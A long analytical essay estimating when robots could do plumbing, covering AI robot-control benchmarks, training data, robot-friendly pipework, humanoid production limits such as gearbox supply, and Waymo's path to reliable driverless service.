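Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds the same acceleration across many tests, including five it tracks from January 2025. In August, the best system could do a quarter of the tasks in those five tests at least four times out of five. By late November, that share had reached 43%, after growing by only eight percentage points over the whole previous year. Precision tasks improved sharply after showing no measurable progress in that year.

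The best systems are still slow and expensive. On the hardest real-robot tasks that Playground tracks, the top model finishes one in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Computing alone therefore costs $230 an hour, more than many plumbers charge. If progress continued at the pace since September, the top model would finish nine in ten within a year, with each success taking about three minutes and costing $12. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter. Three months of progress is a short basis for a one-year projection, so the lower estimate deserves at least as much weight as the higher one.

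Models built specifically for robots have also improved. In November, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), its success rate rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox, from 29% to 75% at taking a mug off a hook, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. In a trial at Mercedes-Benz car plants, a humanoid using the model picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them with 96% success. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that DeepMind didn't disclose how many attempts this covered or how fast the robot worked.

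Even a 96% success rate on each step would be too low for repairing the leak, because the robot would complete all nine steps only 69% of the time (0.96^9). It could repeat some steps, such as cleaning the pipe, until they succeeded, but trying again wouldn't help if it cut the wrong pipe.

The best models still fail some tests completely. Robots' Last Exam, which opened to the public on 28 November, tests robots in ten real workplace scenes, including making milk tea and running a till. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for robot control, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). A model that can tie a knot in a laboratory may therefore still be unable to work an ordinary shift.

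### Where the skill will come from

Researchers disagree about whether robots need a large amount of physical training data or whether a sufficiently intelligent general model can control them with little of it. This affects the lag because AGI is, by definition, a very intelligent general model. If such a model is enough, good control will arrive with AGI or before it; otherwise, someone will have to collect the physical data.

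Physical Intelligence argues that the obstacle is a lack of training data. People don't post instructions for how to move your arm while scrubbing a pan, because they all know how to do it but can't put it into words. The company ran Holson's tasks again with a model that understood images and language but hadn't been trained on robot data. Given the same extra training on each task as the company's own model, it never completed a task and got 9% of the way through on average, compared with 72% for the company's model.

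The case for general models has become much stronger since then, though it started weak. In July, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reported that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly. On simulated kitchen tasks, they succeeded at most 5.5% of the time. They were also far too slow to balance a legged robot, which needs about 83 corrections a second, because they could make fewer than one. They did better when they supervised a smaller, faster program that handled the movements.

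In October, Williams (2026) described in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* how GPT-6 Astra used a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image, and called the fifth attempt astonishingly good. General models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system designed for robots. Many general models control robots by writing code, and the models that are better at programming are usually better at robotics.

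Intelligence alone may not have produced the gains. GPT-6.2 Astra is much better with robots than you would expect from its programming ability, and Playground suspects that AI companies have begun training their models specifically for robot use. If so, the recent leap came partly from training data.

A simulated contest in October suggests that a short instruction can supply some of what general models lack. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four leading models beat a specialised robot program at following instructions and understanding space, but all lost to it at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one task, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the researchers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot without trouble. The model could already make the movement but hadn't known to use the handles.

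There are also signs that robots can apply skills to new objects, much as a plumber improvises when the right tool isn't at hand. *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026) describes a robot that had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When researchers replaced the brush with a banana, the robot laid the banana flat against the table and swept with it.

Even if robots need a lot of data, collecting it needn't take decades. Holson says each step towards handling more varied conditions seems to take about ten times as much data. Suppose plumbing consists of 200 distinct operations, each needs nine hours of data in one setting, and two such steps are enough to cover ordinary homes. The total is 200 × 9 × 100, or 180,000 hours. A thousand plumbers wearing sensors could record that much in 180 hours each, less than five weeks of full-time work. The real total could easily be ten times higher,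 which would take them about a year, and rare operations would take longer to capture. If Cotra is right that advanced AI will learn physical skills from far less data, the total would be much lower.

The calculation assumes that the sensors record what matters, which Brooks doubts. Video of a plumber freeing a valve shows the wrist turning but not how hard it turns or what the plumber feels. Researchers at MIT have tried one solution, a glove with a robot hand fixed alongside it. The wearer's fingers move the robot's fingers, which carry touch sensors, so the device records touch along with each movement. Equipment like this would have to become tough enough to wear under a sink. That looks likely to take a few years at most, and the AI companies could start before AGI arrives.

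Simulation could replace some of the recording. One of Binder's readers argued that existing simulators model contact between objects too crudely to teach robots much about handling them, but that improving the simulators mostly takes programming and physics, which AI is already good at. The reader expected large gains in robot control well before AGI.

The recent evidence favours Cotra and Binder on control. General models are learning to control robots before they can do all remote work, so AGI will probably be able to control any body that people give it. The evidence on bodies is thinner, because the tests mostly use light objects on tables. They reveal little about whether a machine can work for an hour on its side in a cupboard, or how often it would need repair afterwards.

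### Pipework designed for machines

The work could also become easier for robots. Factories have adapted tasks to robots for decades, and Binder expects a newly built industrial economy to go much further, using parts that line up on pins, and connectors that a simple gripper can push together. Subsea engineers already use such fittings because divers can't reach the equipment.

Plumbing has started to change in the same direction, for reasons unrelated to robots. A press fitting is a metal sleeve with a rubber seal inside. The plumber slides it over the pipe and squeezes it with a powered tool for a few seconds, without flame or solder. The tool replaces much of the skill needed to make the joint. Manufacturers design some of these fittings to leak during the pressure test if nobody has pressed them, which would catch one of the mistakes a robot is more likely to make.

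Prefabrication removes more of the awkward work. A factory can assemble a bathroom with its pipes in place, test it and deliver it, leaving a few connections to make on site. Data-centre builders already install entire power rooms this way. Replaceable modules similarly remove awkward work from repairs. If a boiler's pump, valves and controls came as one cartridge behind a panel, a robot could swap the cartridge and send the old one to a workshop, where another machine could take it apart on a well-lit bench. Aircraft mechanics and data-centre technicians often make repairs this way.

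An architect who expected robots to do the plumbing could also run each pipe in one unbroken length from a central manifold, with joints only at the two ends, behind removable panels. Leaks behind the wall would then be very rare, and repairing one would require very little reach or sense of touch.

None of this changes the pipes already in people's walls. Press fittings help a little in old houses because they replace soldering, but the jaws of the press tool need room around the pipe. The old pipe may also be bent, corroded, thick with paint or an obsolete size. A modular boiler can go into an old house when the previous boiler fails, but the pipes leading to it may stay for another 50 years.

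If a country adds 1% to its housing each year and makes every new home easy for robots to work in, such homes will be about a tenth of the total after ten years, and they will need fewer repairs because they are new. Robots could take over installation in new buildings sooner, and this is a large part of plumbers' work. But prefabrication may eliminate those hours before a robot plumber can do them. The date at which robots do half of all plumbing hours could then shift by several years, depending on whether a machine that assembles bathrooms in a factory counts as doing plumbing.

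## How fast could robot production grow?

Robots that could repair old pipework would still have to be manufactured. Denain and Rivière asked how quickly output could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assumed huge demand and plenty of money, with ordinary people running the factories, and concluded that the world could plausibly make several million humanoids a year after three years. Todd used simpler arithmetic and thought a billion a year might be possible within five years.

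### What factories make now

The doubling times below are Denain and Rivière's estimates from the trend between 2022 and 2025.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

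If all these trends continued, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031, three times as many as quadrupeds, but Denain and Rivière don't trust that figure. Growing from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than growing from 500,000 to a million. In addition, most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, because the machines could do little useful work. The quadruped trend is a better guide, since companies buy quadrupeds to inspect and guard industrial sites.

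The humanoid trend has nearly held in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that more than 22,000 were shipped in the first half of the year, almost four times as many as a year earlier. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) gives Counterpoint's third-quarter count as over 16,000, bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000. That is 3.4 times Denain and Rivière's figure for 2025, which implies a doubling time of just under seven months.

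Other counts differ a lot. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two for the first half of the year: 19,100 worldwide from one research firm, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because at the current pace output grows from the lowest count to the highest in about four months.

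A bigger reason for doubt is that entertainment, research and data collection still took more than 60% of humanoids in the first half of 2026, while factories and warehouses took 18%, or about 4,000 robots. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from shops, theme parks and other public places. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) includes a forecast of 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030. At that rate, the doubling time would rise to about 16 months.

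### Tesla's targets

Tesla has missed its production targets by a wide margin. It originally planned to build 5,000 of its Optimus humanoids in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026, according to the financial site LongPort. Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* lists Tesla among several companies that each shipped between 150 and 500 humanoids in 2025. The Chinese company AgiBot shipped 5,168 that year, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026).

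Tesla's output has grown quickly since then. 财联社's *特斯拉Optimus新消息* (2026) relays a press report, based on unnamed insiders, that Tesla went from dozens of robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week by August, and that managers wanted more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. Even if Tesla had reached 1,000 a week at the start of September, it would have built only about 17,000 more by the end of December, a third of its target for 2026. Tesla hasn't published a figure that would confirm or refute the report, and its third-quarter results left the entry for Optimus capacity blank (易, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, 2026).

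Chinese makers have been closer to their targets, and one of them, UBTECH, has raised its 2026 target from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000. But it had delivered only about 1,000 by mid-year, so it would need to deliver about 4,000 in the second half to meet the new target.

### What happens when demand jumps

Robot makers' current growth doesn't show how fast they could grow if everyone wanted a robot at once, so Denain and Rivière looked at six cases in which a war suddenly raised demand for a manufactured product. In the table, growth of 2.8 means factories made 2.8 times as much each year as the year before. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

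| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| World output of small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
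| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière take 1.4 to 2.2 as the speed-up in the most comparable cases, which leaves out the two extremes. Rubber output could multiply quickly because it started near zero, and even with enormous government funding the industry took four years to build. The drone figure covers the whole world, so it understates how fast production grew in the war itself, where it began in small workshops and rose to more than two million drones a year.

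Denain and Rivière suppose that demand for humanoids jumps at the end of 2027. They expect output to be about 200,000 a year by then, and the doubling time to have lengthened to nine months, which means output grows 2.5-fold each year. Multiplying that by the speed-ups of 1.4 and 2.2 gives 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold annual growth. After three years, output would be between 9 million and 34 million a year, which they round to 10–30 million.

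Their starting point now looks a little low. Output in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to 64,000 robots a year, and doubling every seven months would raise that to over 300,000 by the end of 2027.

An industry already growing 2.5-fold a year may not be able to speed up as much as one that had not been growing. American tank production is the best check on this, because it was already growing 2.6-fold before the shock. If humanoid production grew as fast as tank production did after the shock, it would reach about 18 million a year by the end of 2030, near the middle of the range.

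Denain and Rivière aren't sure whether the wartime cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots. A machine that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more than any product in the table, so investors would have stronger reasons to remove obstacles. But a government at war can order a company to stop making cars.

### Willow Run and Fremont

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run shows how slowly such growth can begin. In January 1941, Ford's production chief, Charles Sorensen, visited the San Diego factory where Consolidated Aircraft was building the B-24 bomber and sketched a plant that could make one every hour. Ford broke ground in Michigan that spring, but it didn't complete its first bombers there until autumn 1942 and had finished only a few dozen by the end of that year.

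One cause was that Ford used methods from the car industry. It stamped parts with hard steel dies, which are cheap for long runs of identical parts but slow to remake, and the Army kept changing the design as combat reports came in. Workers were also hard to find and keep, because the plant stood among farms with little housing nearby. Ford moved some of the work to other sites, and the Army began to introduce its changes in batches. Willow Run reached about a bomber an hour in 1944, three years after Sorensen's sketch. Ford took roughly half of that time to produce the first bomber and the other half to reach that rate.

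Tesla is now doing something similar in Fremont, California. It reported in its second-quarter 2026 update that it had removed its Model S and Model X lines there and begun construction for Optimus. By October it was making robots on the new line. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that most of the equipment for making a million robots a year was already in place. But Elon Musk expected reaching that rate, about 20,000 a week, to take at least another year because parts of the design were still changing. Going from several hundred a week to 20,000 in one year would require production to double about every two months, faster than in any case in the wartime table.

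The early problems in Fremont mostly involve small parts. 财联社 reports that robot parts are much smaller than car parts and need more accurate assembly, and that at several stations the equipment holding them can't align them reliably. Workers still manually assemble the hands and forearms, which contain more than 100 screws and other small pieces. This is evidence against Kokotajlo's view that cars and humanoids need similar precision. Some suppliers that made good parts for prototypes have also had trouble making them in bulk. On an earlier investor call, Musk said that for Optimus "there is no supply chain", and that the first part of the production increase would be "quite flat and long" (AllMind transcript).

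### Buildings and workers

Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, one of Denain and Rivière's main reference points for construction time, went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. The fastest new factories in China take six to nine months and most take 10 to 12, while a comparable factory in most Western countries takes two years or more. Western companies can save time by refitting car plants. Ford converted a three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Refitting saves less time in China, where a new factory can be built about as quickly.

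All these times end when production starts. Judging by Willow Run and Fremont, reaching full output would take at least another year, and probably longer if the product's design is still changing.

Denain and Rivière use RoboFab, a plant where the American company Agility makes humanoids, to estimate how many factories the world would need. RoboFab has 70,000 square feet of floor and a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume it will make 60% of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to a typical car factory's 0.1 cars. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would require around 110 million square feet, or about 20 plants on the scale of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000.

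This estimate relies heavily on Agility's target. RoboFab currently makes 150 to 500 robots a year, so the estimate assumes the same floor space will produce 12 to 40 times as many. The staffing figure may also be too low. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and with the same number of workers per square foot, factories for ten million robots would need nearly 800,000. That is still small compared with China's manufacturing workforce, and Denain and Rivière think most of the jobs require so little skill that people could train for them while the factories were being built.

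### The speed reducer ceiling

New factories can't build robots without parts. A humanoid typically needs 20 to 40 speed reducers, the gearboxes at its joints. Denain and Rivière estimate how many humanoids the current supply allows by dividing the world's yearly output of each type of reducer by the number that one robot uses.

| Type of reducer | Typical joints | World output per year | Per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
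|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1,000,000 |

A robot needs all three types, so the smallest result, 500,000 robots a year, is the ceiling. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025 but only about eight times the annualized rate in the third quarter of 2026. If output kept doubling every seven months and reducer makers didn't expand, output would reach the ceiling in the spring of 2028. If Optimus used the same mix of reducers, Tesla's planned production of a million a year in Fremont would need twice the world's current supply of planetary and cycloidal reducers.

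The true ceiling is lower, because the calculation assumes that every reducer in the world goes into humanoids and none into industrial arms. It also assumes fairly simple hands. Tesla's current design has around 50 actuators in each hand. If most of the industry did the same, Denain and Rivière think each robot might need three times as many reducers or more, which would cut the ceiling to about 170,000. Robot plumbers might manage with simpler hands, since better software has often made up for simple grippers, but reaching behind a basin is one of the tasks more likely to need the extra joints.

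Reducer makers can expand production, though. The parts need accuracy to within micrometres, rather than the nanometres required for computer chips, and they don't have to be made in a clean room. Chinese firms are already taking market share from Japanese ones by accepting lower profits and working close to their customers. Denain and Rivière expect supply to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a jump in demand. If demand does jump, they think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

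Other parts would also be scarce by then. Existing supplies of torque sensors, and of the encoders that measure a joint's position, are each enough for about 1.25 million humanoids a year. Supplies of roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a push or pull, are enough for 1.5 million, and supplies of servo motors for about 4.5 million. Making ten million humanoids a year would therefore take 20 times today's output of planetary and cycloidal reducers, eight times as many torque sensors and more than twice as many servo motors. The true limits may be higher than these estimates, because public data on such parts is patchy. Cameras, bearings and batteries would not limit production at this scale.

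### Three years after a jump in demand

Putting factories and parts together, Denain and Rivière estimate how fast the world could be making humanoids at the end of 2030 if demand jumped at the end of 2027:

- 1.5 to 3 million a year seems clearly achievable;
- 5 to 10 million is plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several rounds of new factories open on time;
- more than 15 million would need unusually good luck, and probably robots with simple hands.

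These figures are lower than the 10–30 million they got from the wartime cases, because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years of rapid growth. Output of simpler machines could be higher. They expect 8 to 15 million quadrupeds a year and think 100 to 200 million drones is achievable.

For someone who needs a plumber, the total number of robots matters more than the number made each year. If output rose smoothly from 200,000 a year to 7.5 million, factories would make about six million humanoids over the three years, more than half of them in the last year. The real total would be somewhat lower because of the slow start. It would still be enough to put robots into many trades at once, but factories and warehouses would probably get most of them, since a single customer there can use thousands.

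### Todd's estimate of a billion a year

Todd estimates that a humanoid robot might eventually cost about $2,000. If production rose a thousandfold from about 10,000 a year, the learning curve implies that the cost of each robot would fall from $100,000 to roughly $10,000. Because a humanoid contains only about a tenth of the material in a car, Todd suggests the cost might eventually fall another tenfold, to $1,000. He then doubles that figure because the parts for fine movement may stay expensive.

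A thousandfold increase from 10,000 robots a year would be ten million a year, the top of the range that Denain and Rivière call plausible for 2030. Todd's $10,000 robot is therefore consistent with their report. The further drop to $2,000 is much more speculative, because a robot's cost comes mostly from precision parts and depends little on the weight of its metal and plastic.

A robot's body would cost little per hour to own and run. A $10,000 robot working nonstop for three years costs about 40 cents an hour. Todd allows a third of its price each year for maintenance, which roughly doubles this, and electricity adds three cents. One reader objected that a car running 20 hours a day would need about 22 times the usual maintenance, or more than twice its price every year. At that ratio, the robot would cost about $3 an hour, a small fraction of a plumber's wage. Computing could cost more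 than the body at first. Todd guessed up to $10 an hour, falling by two-thirds each year, but the best general models cost about $230 an hour on the hardest robot tasks in late 2026. At Todd's rate of decline, that would take nearly three years to fall to $10.

With costs this low, Todd thinks demand could quickly reach a billion robots a year. To see whether factories could keep up, he compares robots with cars by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg. If car factories switched to 80 kg robots and were half as productive per kilogram, they could make

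135 billion × 0.5 / 80 ≈ 840 million robots a year,

or about a billion. Because car companies switched to tanks and aircraft within a few years in the Second World War, Todd thinks this could perhaps happen in under five.

He acknowledges that much depends on the conversion. In many years, Tesla more than doubled its car production, but even doubling every year, it would take 17 years to go from 10,000 robots to a billion. At 30% annual growth, which many large companies have sustained, it would take 44 years.

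### Why the two estimates are so far apart

Todd's figure of a billion is more than 100 times the several million that Denain and Rivière expect. Part of the gap arises because Todd allows up to five years and they allow three. If humanoid output reached 7.5 million a year at the end of 2030 and then kept growing 3.5- to 5.5-fold a year, it would be between 90 and 230 million two years later. Todd's figure would still be 4 to 11 times higher, and that growth rate would be hard to sustain at such a scale.

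Components account for much of the rest. Measuring by weight treats a kilogram of gearbox like a kilogram of car door. A billion humanoids a year would need ten billion planetary and cycloidal reducers, which car plants don't make. That is 2,000 times the current supply. Even if supply grew 30-fold, which Denain and Rivière consider the top of the plausible range, there would be enough reducers for only about 15 million robots a year, however many car plants had been refitted. A robot that draws 0.3 kW also needs about 2 kWh of batteries to work for seven hours, so making a billion a year would use all of today's battery production.

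The number of robots a converted car factory could make is less certain than the weights suggest. Todd's figures imply about nine robots in place of each car, but Denain and Rivière found that car plants and robot plants make about the same number of machines per square foot, which implies roughly one robot per car. At that rate, converting every car factory in the world would yield about 80 million humanoids a year, a tenth of Todd's estimate.

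Production at Fremont may show which ratio is closer to the truth. Tesla used to list the capacity of its Model S and Model X line as 100,000 cars a year, so a million robots a year from the same space would be ten per car, slightly better than Todd assumed. At 400 robots a week, the line would be making about one robot for every five cars it could once have built. If Tesla does reach 20,000 a week, the estimate from floor area will look far too pessimistic, and the main remaining objection to Todd's figure will be about parts.

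A commenter on Todd's essay who seemed to know manufacturing thought even this was the wrong comparison, because a humanoid is more like a surgical robot or a chipmaking machine, which people still largely build by hand. They thought each humanoid would need careful calibration, and expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. That estimate already looks too long, at least for today's simpler humanoids. AgiBot had built 20,000 in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The commenter also said that factories run short of materials more often than floor space, which fits what Tesla has found.

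### Superintelligent managers and robot workers

Production could grow faster than Denain and Rivière estimate, because they assume that ordinary engineers and managers run everything, and they mostly set aside the possibility of robots building more robots.

Superintelligent direction could help most by shortening the slow start. If it cut six months from the time needed to build factories, and output then grew 3.5- to 5.5-fold a year, the world would be making about twice as many robots at the end of 2030 as it otherwise would. Todd guesses that superintelligence could make the whole process 2 to 10 times faster, which would shorten Denain and Rivière's three years to between four and 18 months. Four months is half the time Tesla needed just to start production in Shanghai, so the fast end of that range would depend on refitting existing buildings much more quickly than anyone has yet done.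 Kokotajlo's guess of a billion robots a year within about a year would also require such fast refitting, as well as a way around the shortage of reducers.

Robot workers would probably do little to speed up robot production in the first couple of years, because factories making ten million humanoids a year need fewer than a million workers, and companies could hire that many people. Robots would become more useful once they could work night shifts in the plants that make reducers, or build the machines that grind the gears. Denain and Rivière expect this to speed up production after the first few waves.

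The rest of the economy wouldn't hold robot makers back at first either. In Binder's models the whole economy takes about a year to double, but a small industry can grow much faster by taking metal, machines and workers from larger ones. Ten million humanoids would weigh less than 1% as much as the cars the world makes each year. A billion would weigh more than half as much, and by then robot makers would be competing with everyone else for materials.

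Each doubling of factory capacity before the start event also shortens the wait, by five to seven months at the growth rates Denain and Rivière expect after a shock.

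## What driverless cars show about reliability

Factories could produce a million robots before anyone trusted one to work alone in a customer's house. Driverless cars are the closest thing to a completed test of how long it takes to earn that trust. In 2008, a converted Toyota Prius delivered a pizza across the San Francisco Bay Bridge under police escort for a television programme, and Google started its driverless-car project in January 2009. The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, about 12 years after the Prius demonstration.

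### Waymo's record

| Milestone | Date | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Google starts the project | January 2009 | 0 |
| First public-road ride without a driver or escort (Austin) | Autumn 2015 | 6.8 |
| Testing with nobody at the wheel (Phoenix suburbs) | Late 2017 | 8.8 |
| Taxi service opens, mostly with safety drivers (Phoenix) | December 2018 | 9.9 |
| Driverless service opens to the public (Phoenix) | October 2020 | 11.7 |
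| Second metropolitan area opens to everyone (San Francisco) | June 2024 | 15.4 |
| Service in five metropolitan areas | June 2025 | 16.4 |
| Service in 15 metropolitan areas | October 2026 | 17.7 |

A blind man in Austin rode in a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Members of the public could not order a driverless ride until five years later, and then only in part of Phoenix. For a robot plumber, the equivalent of the Austin ride would be the first successful repair in a real house.

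Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). About 11.3 million people, or 3% of Americans, live in its service areas.

Waymo's ridership growth has slowed as the service has become larger. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months, and projected a million a week by early 2026. But in February 2026 Waymo was giving a little over 400,000 a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Weekly rides reached half a million in March, and in October *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) still put the figure at "upwards of a half-million."

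Waymo's driverless service is probably doubling about every year and a half. Its fleet grew from 3,000 cars in March to 4,000 in October, a doubling time of 17 months. Official data show that its California rides in September were 50% above the previous September (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), which implies a doubling time of 20 months. Waymo's reported plan for 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 would require the fleet to double every six months. Humanoid robot output is now growing at about that pace, also from a small base, and could slow as Waymo's growth has.

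### Where the time went

Cars were available long before Waymo could use them. In 2018 it announced orders for up to 20,000 Jaguars and 62,000 Chrysler minivans, but it ended up ordering only 3,500 Jaguars and had retired its minivans by March 2023. Permission wasn't the main obstacle in Phoenix either, since Waymo was testing there with nobody at the wheel three years before it opened the service to the public. Early laser scanners cost $75,000 each, but Waymo cut that by about 90% in 2017. Waymo therefore spent most of the first 11.7 years making the software reliable.

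Waymo took another 44 months to open its service to everyone in San Francisco. It began giving its own staff rides there without a safety driver after 17 months, and applied for the final permit nine months later. California took eight months to grant the permit, and Waymo then admitted riders gradually over the remaining ten months.

Waymo expanded to later cities much faster. Between April and October 2026, it started service in ten metropolitan areas, two of them with waiting lists. It still tests in each new place, first on closed courses and then in phases on public roads, but it can now prepare many cities at once. Permits matter more at this stage. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved Waymo for San Diego in November 2025, a second regulator gave its approval in August 2026, and public rides began two months later.

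Vehicle supply and money have also become more important. Stumpf points out that more cars need more depots, cleaners and remote staff. Alphabet's division for newer businesses, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. However, more cars might not have meant more rides in California. Hubbard found that the share of miles driven there without a passenger rose from 41% to 48% in one quarter.

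Software took roughly 12 to 14 of the nearly 18 years, including the time spent adapting it to San Francisco. Permits delayed San Francisco by about eight months and San Diego by perhaps nine, though Waymo was expanding elsewhere during the San Diego delay. Launching city by city, buying cars and building depots took most of the remaining time, but these overlapped too much to estimate separately.

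### Why the last 1% takes so long

Lee observes that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases long before anyone could predict when it would handle 99.99%. This is because engineers learn from failures, which become harder to find as a machine improves. Suppose a test fleet meets 1,000 difficult situations a day, and engineers need to see 100 failures to make the software ten times more reliable. If the software handles 99% of those situations, collecting 100 failures takes 10 days. At 99.9%, it takes 100 days.

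| Share of cases handled | Cases per failure | Cases needed to see 100 failures | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Going from 90% to 99% reliability takes one day of testing, while going from 99% to 99.99% takes 110 days. The real difference could be larger, because common failures often share a cause, but rare ones tend to be unlike each other and might each need a separate fix.

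A fleet ten times as large would cut each of these waits to a tenth. That is a reason for optimism about robots, if factories can make millions of them. But a company can't send thousands of machines that fail once in 100 cases into people's homes without supervision. Waymo solved this problem with safety drivers. A plumbing company could send a human plumber with each robot to finish the repair if the robot failed, but this would be expensive.

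Simulation can supply some of the missing cases. Waymo has run 25,000 virtual cars through computer models of real cities, yet it still needed years on the road. Second Thoughts contrasts this with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Chess can be simulated exactly because its rules are complete, but a simulated street contains only what its designers thought to include. Waymo's simulations presumably left out one problem that Second Thoughts describes, in which the company's cars crowded into a parking lot at night and honked at one another, annoying people in the flats next door.

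### Measuring rare failures

After engineers fix a problem, they still have to show that the machine is safe. If serious crashes happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). This falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So to be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, a company has to drive about 3/*r* miles without a serious crash.

On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes per million miles that kill or seriously injure someone, according to Waymo. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars match that rate therefore takes at least 14 million miles. Google's cars had driven little more than a million miles by the end of 2015, after nearly seven years. Waymo's cars now drive over four million miles a week and could cover 14 million in under a month. Deaths are rarer, with roughly one for every 80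 million miles on American roads, so the same test for deaths would take 240 million miles. Waymo's total passed that only in spring 2026.

Waymo had about three of these serious crashes over 271 million driverless miles to June 2026, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which analysed about 50 million miles and found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers.

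Austin was the only city in that study where Waymo had a higher rate than human drivers. The study ended in 2024, when Waymo had barely started there. EVMagz reported that even by June 2025, Waymo had driven only 3.2 million miles in the city. Waymo's own figures, which now cover 21 million miles in Austin, show 84% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers have. The city may have been harder at first, or the early result may have been partly chance.

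Reliability in one setting is also imperfect evidence of reliability in another. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Similarly, a robot plumber's excellent record in new flats would be little evidence of its reliability in Victorian terraces.

### How a company loses permission

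In August 2023, California allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise, which General Motors owned, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres.

Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and General Motors ended its funding for robotaxis in December 2024. A company that regulators trusted more might have survived the crash, but Cruise lost its permits less than three months after receiving full permission.

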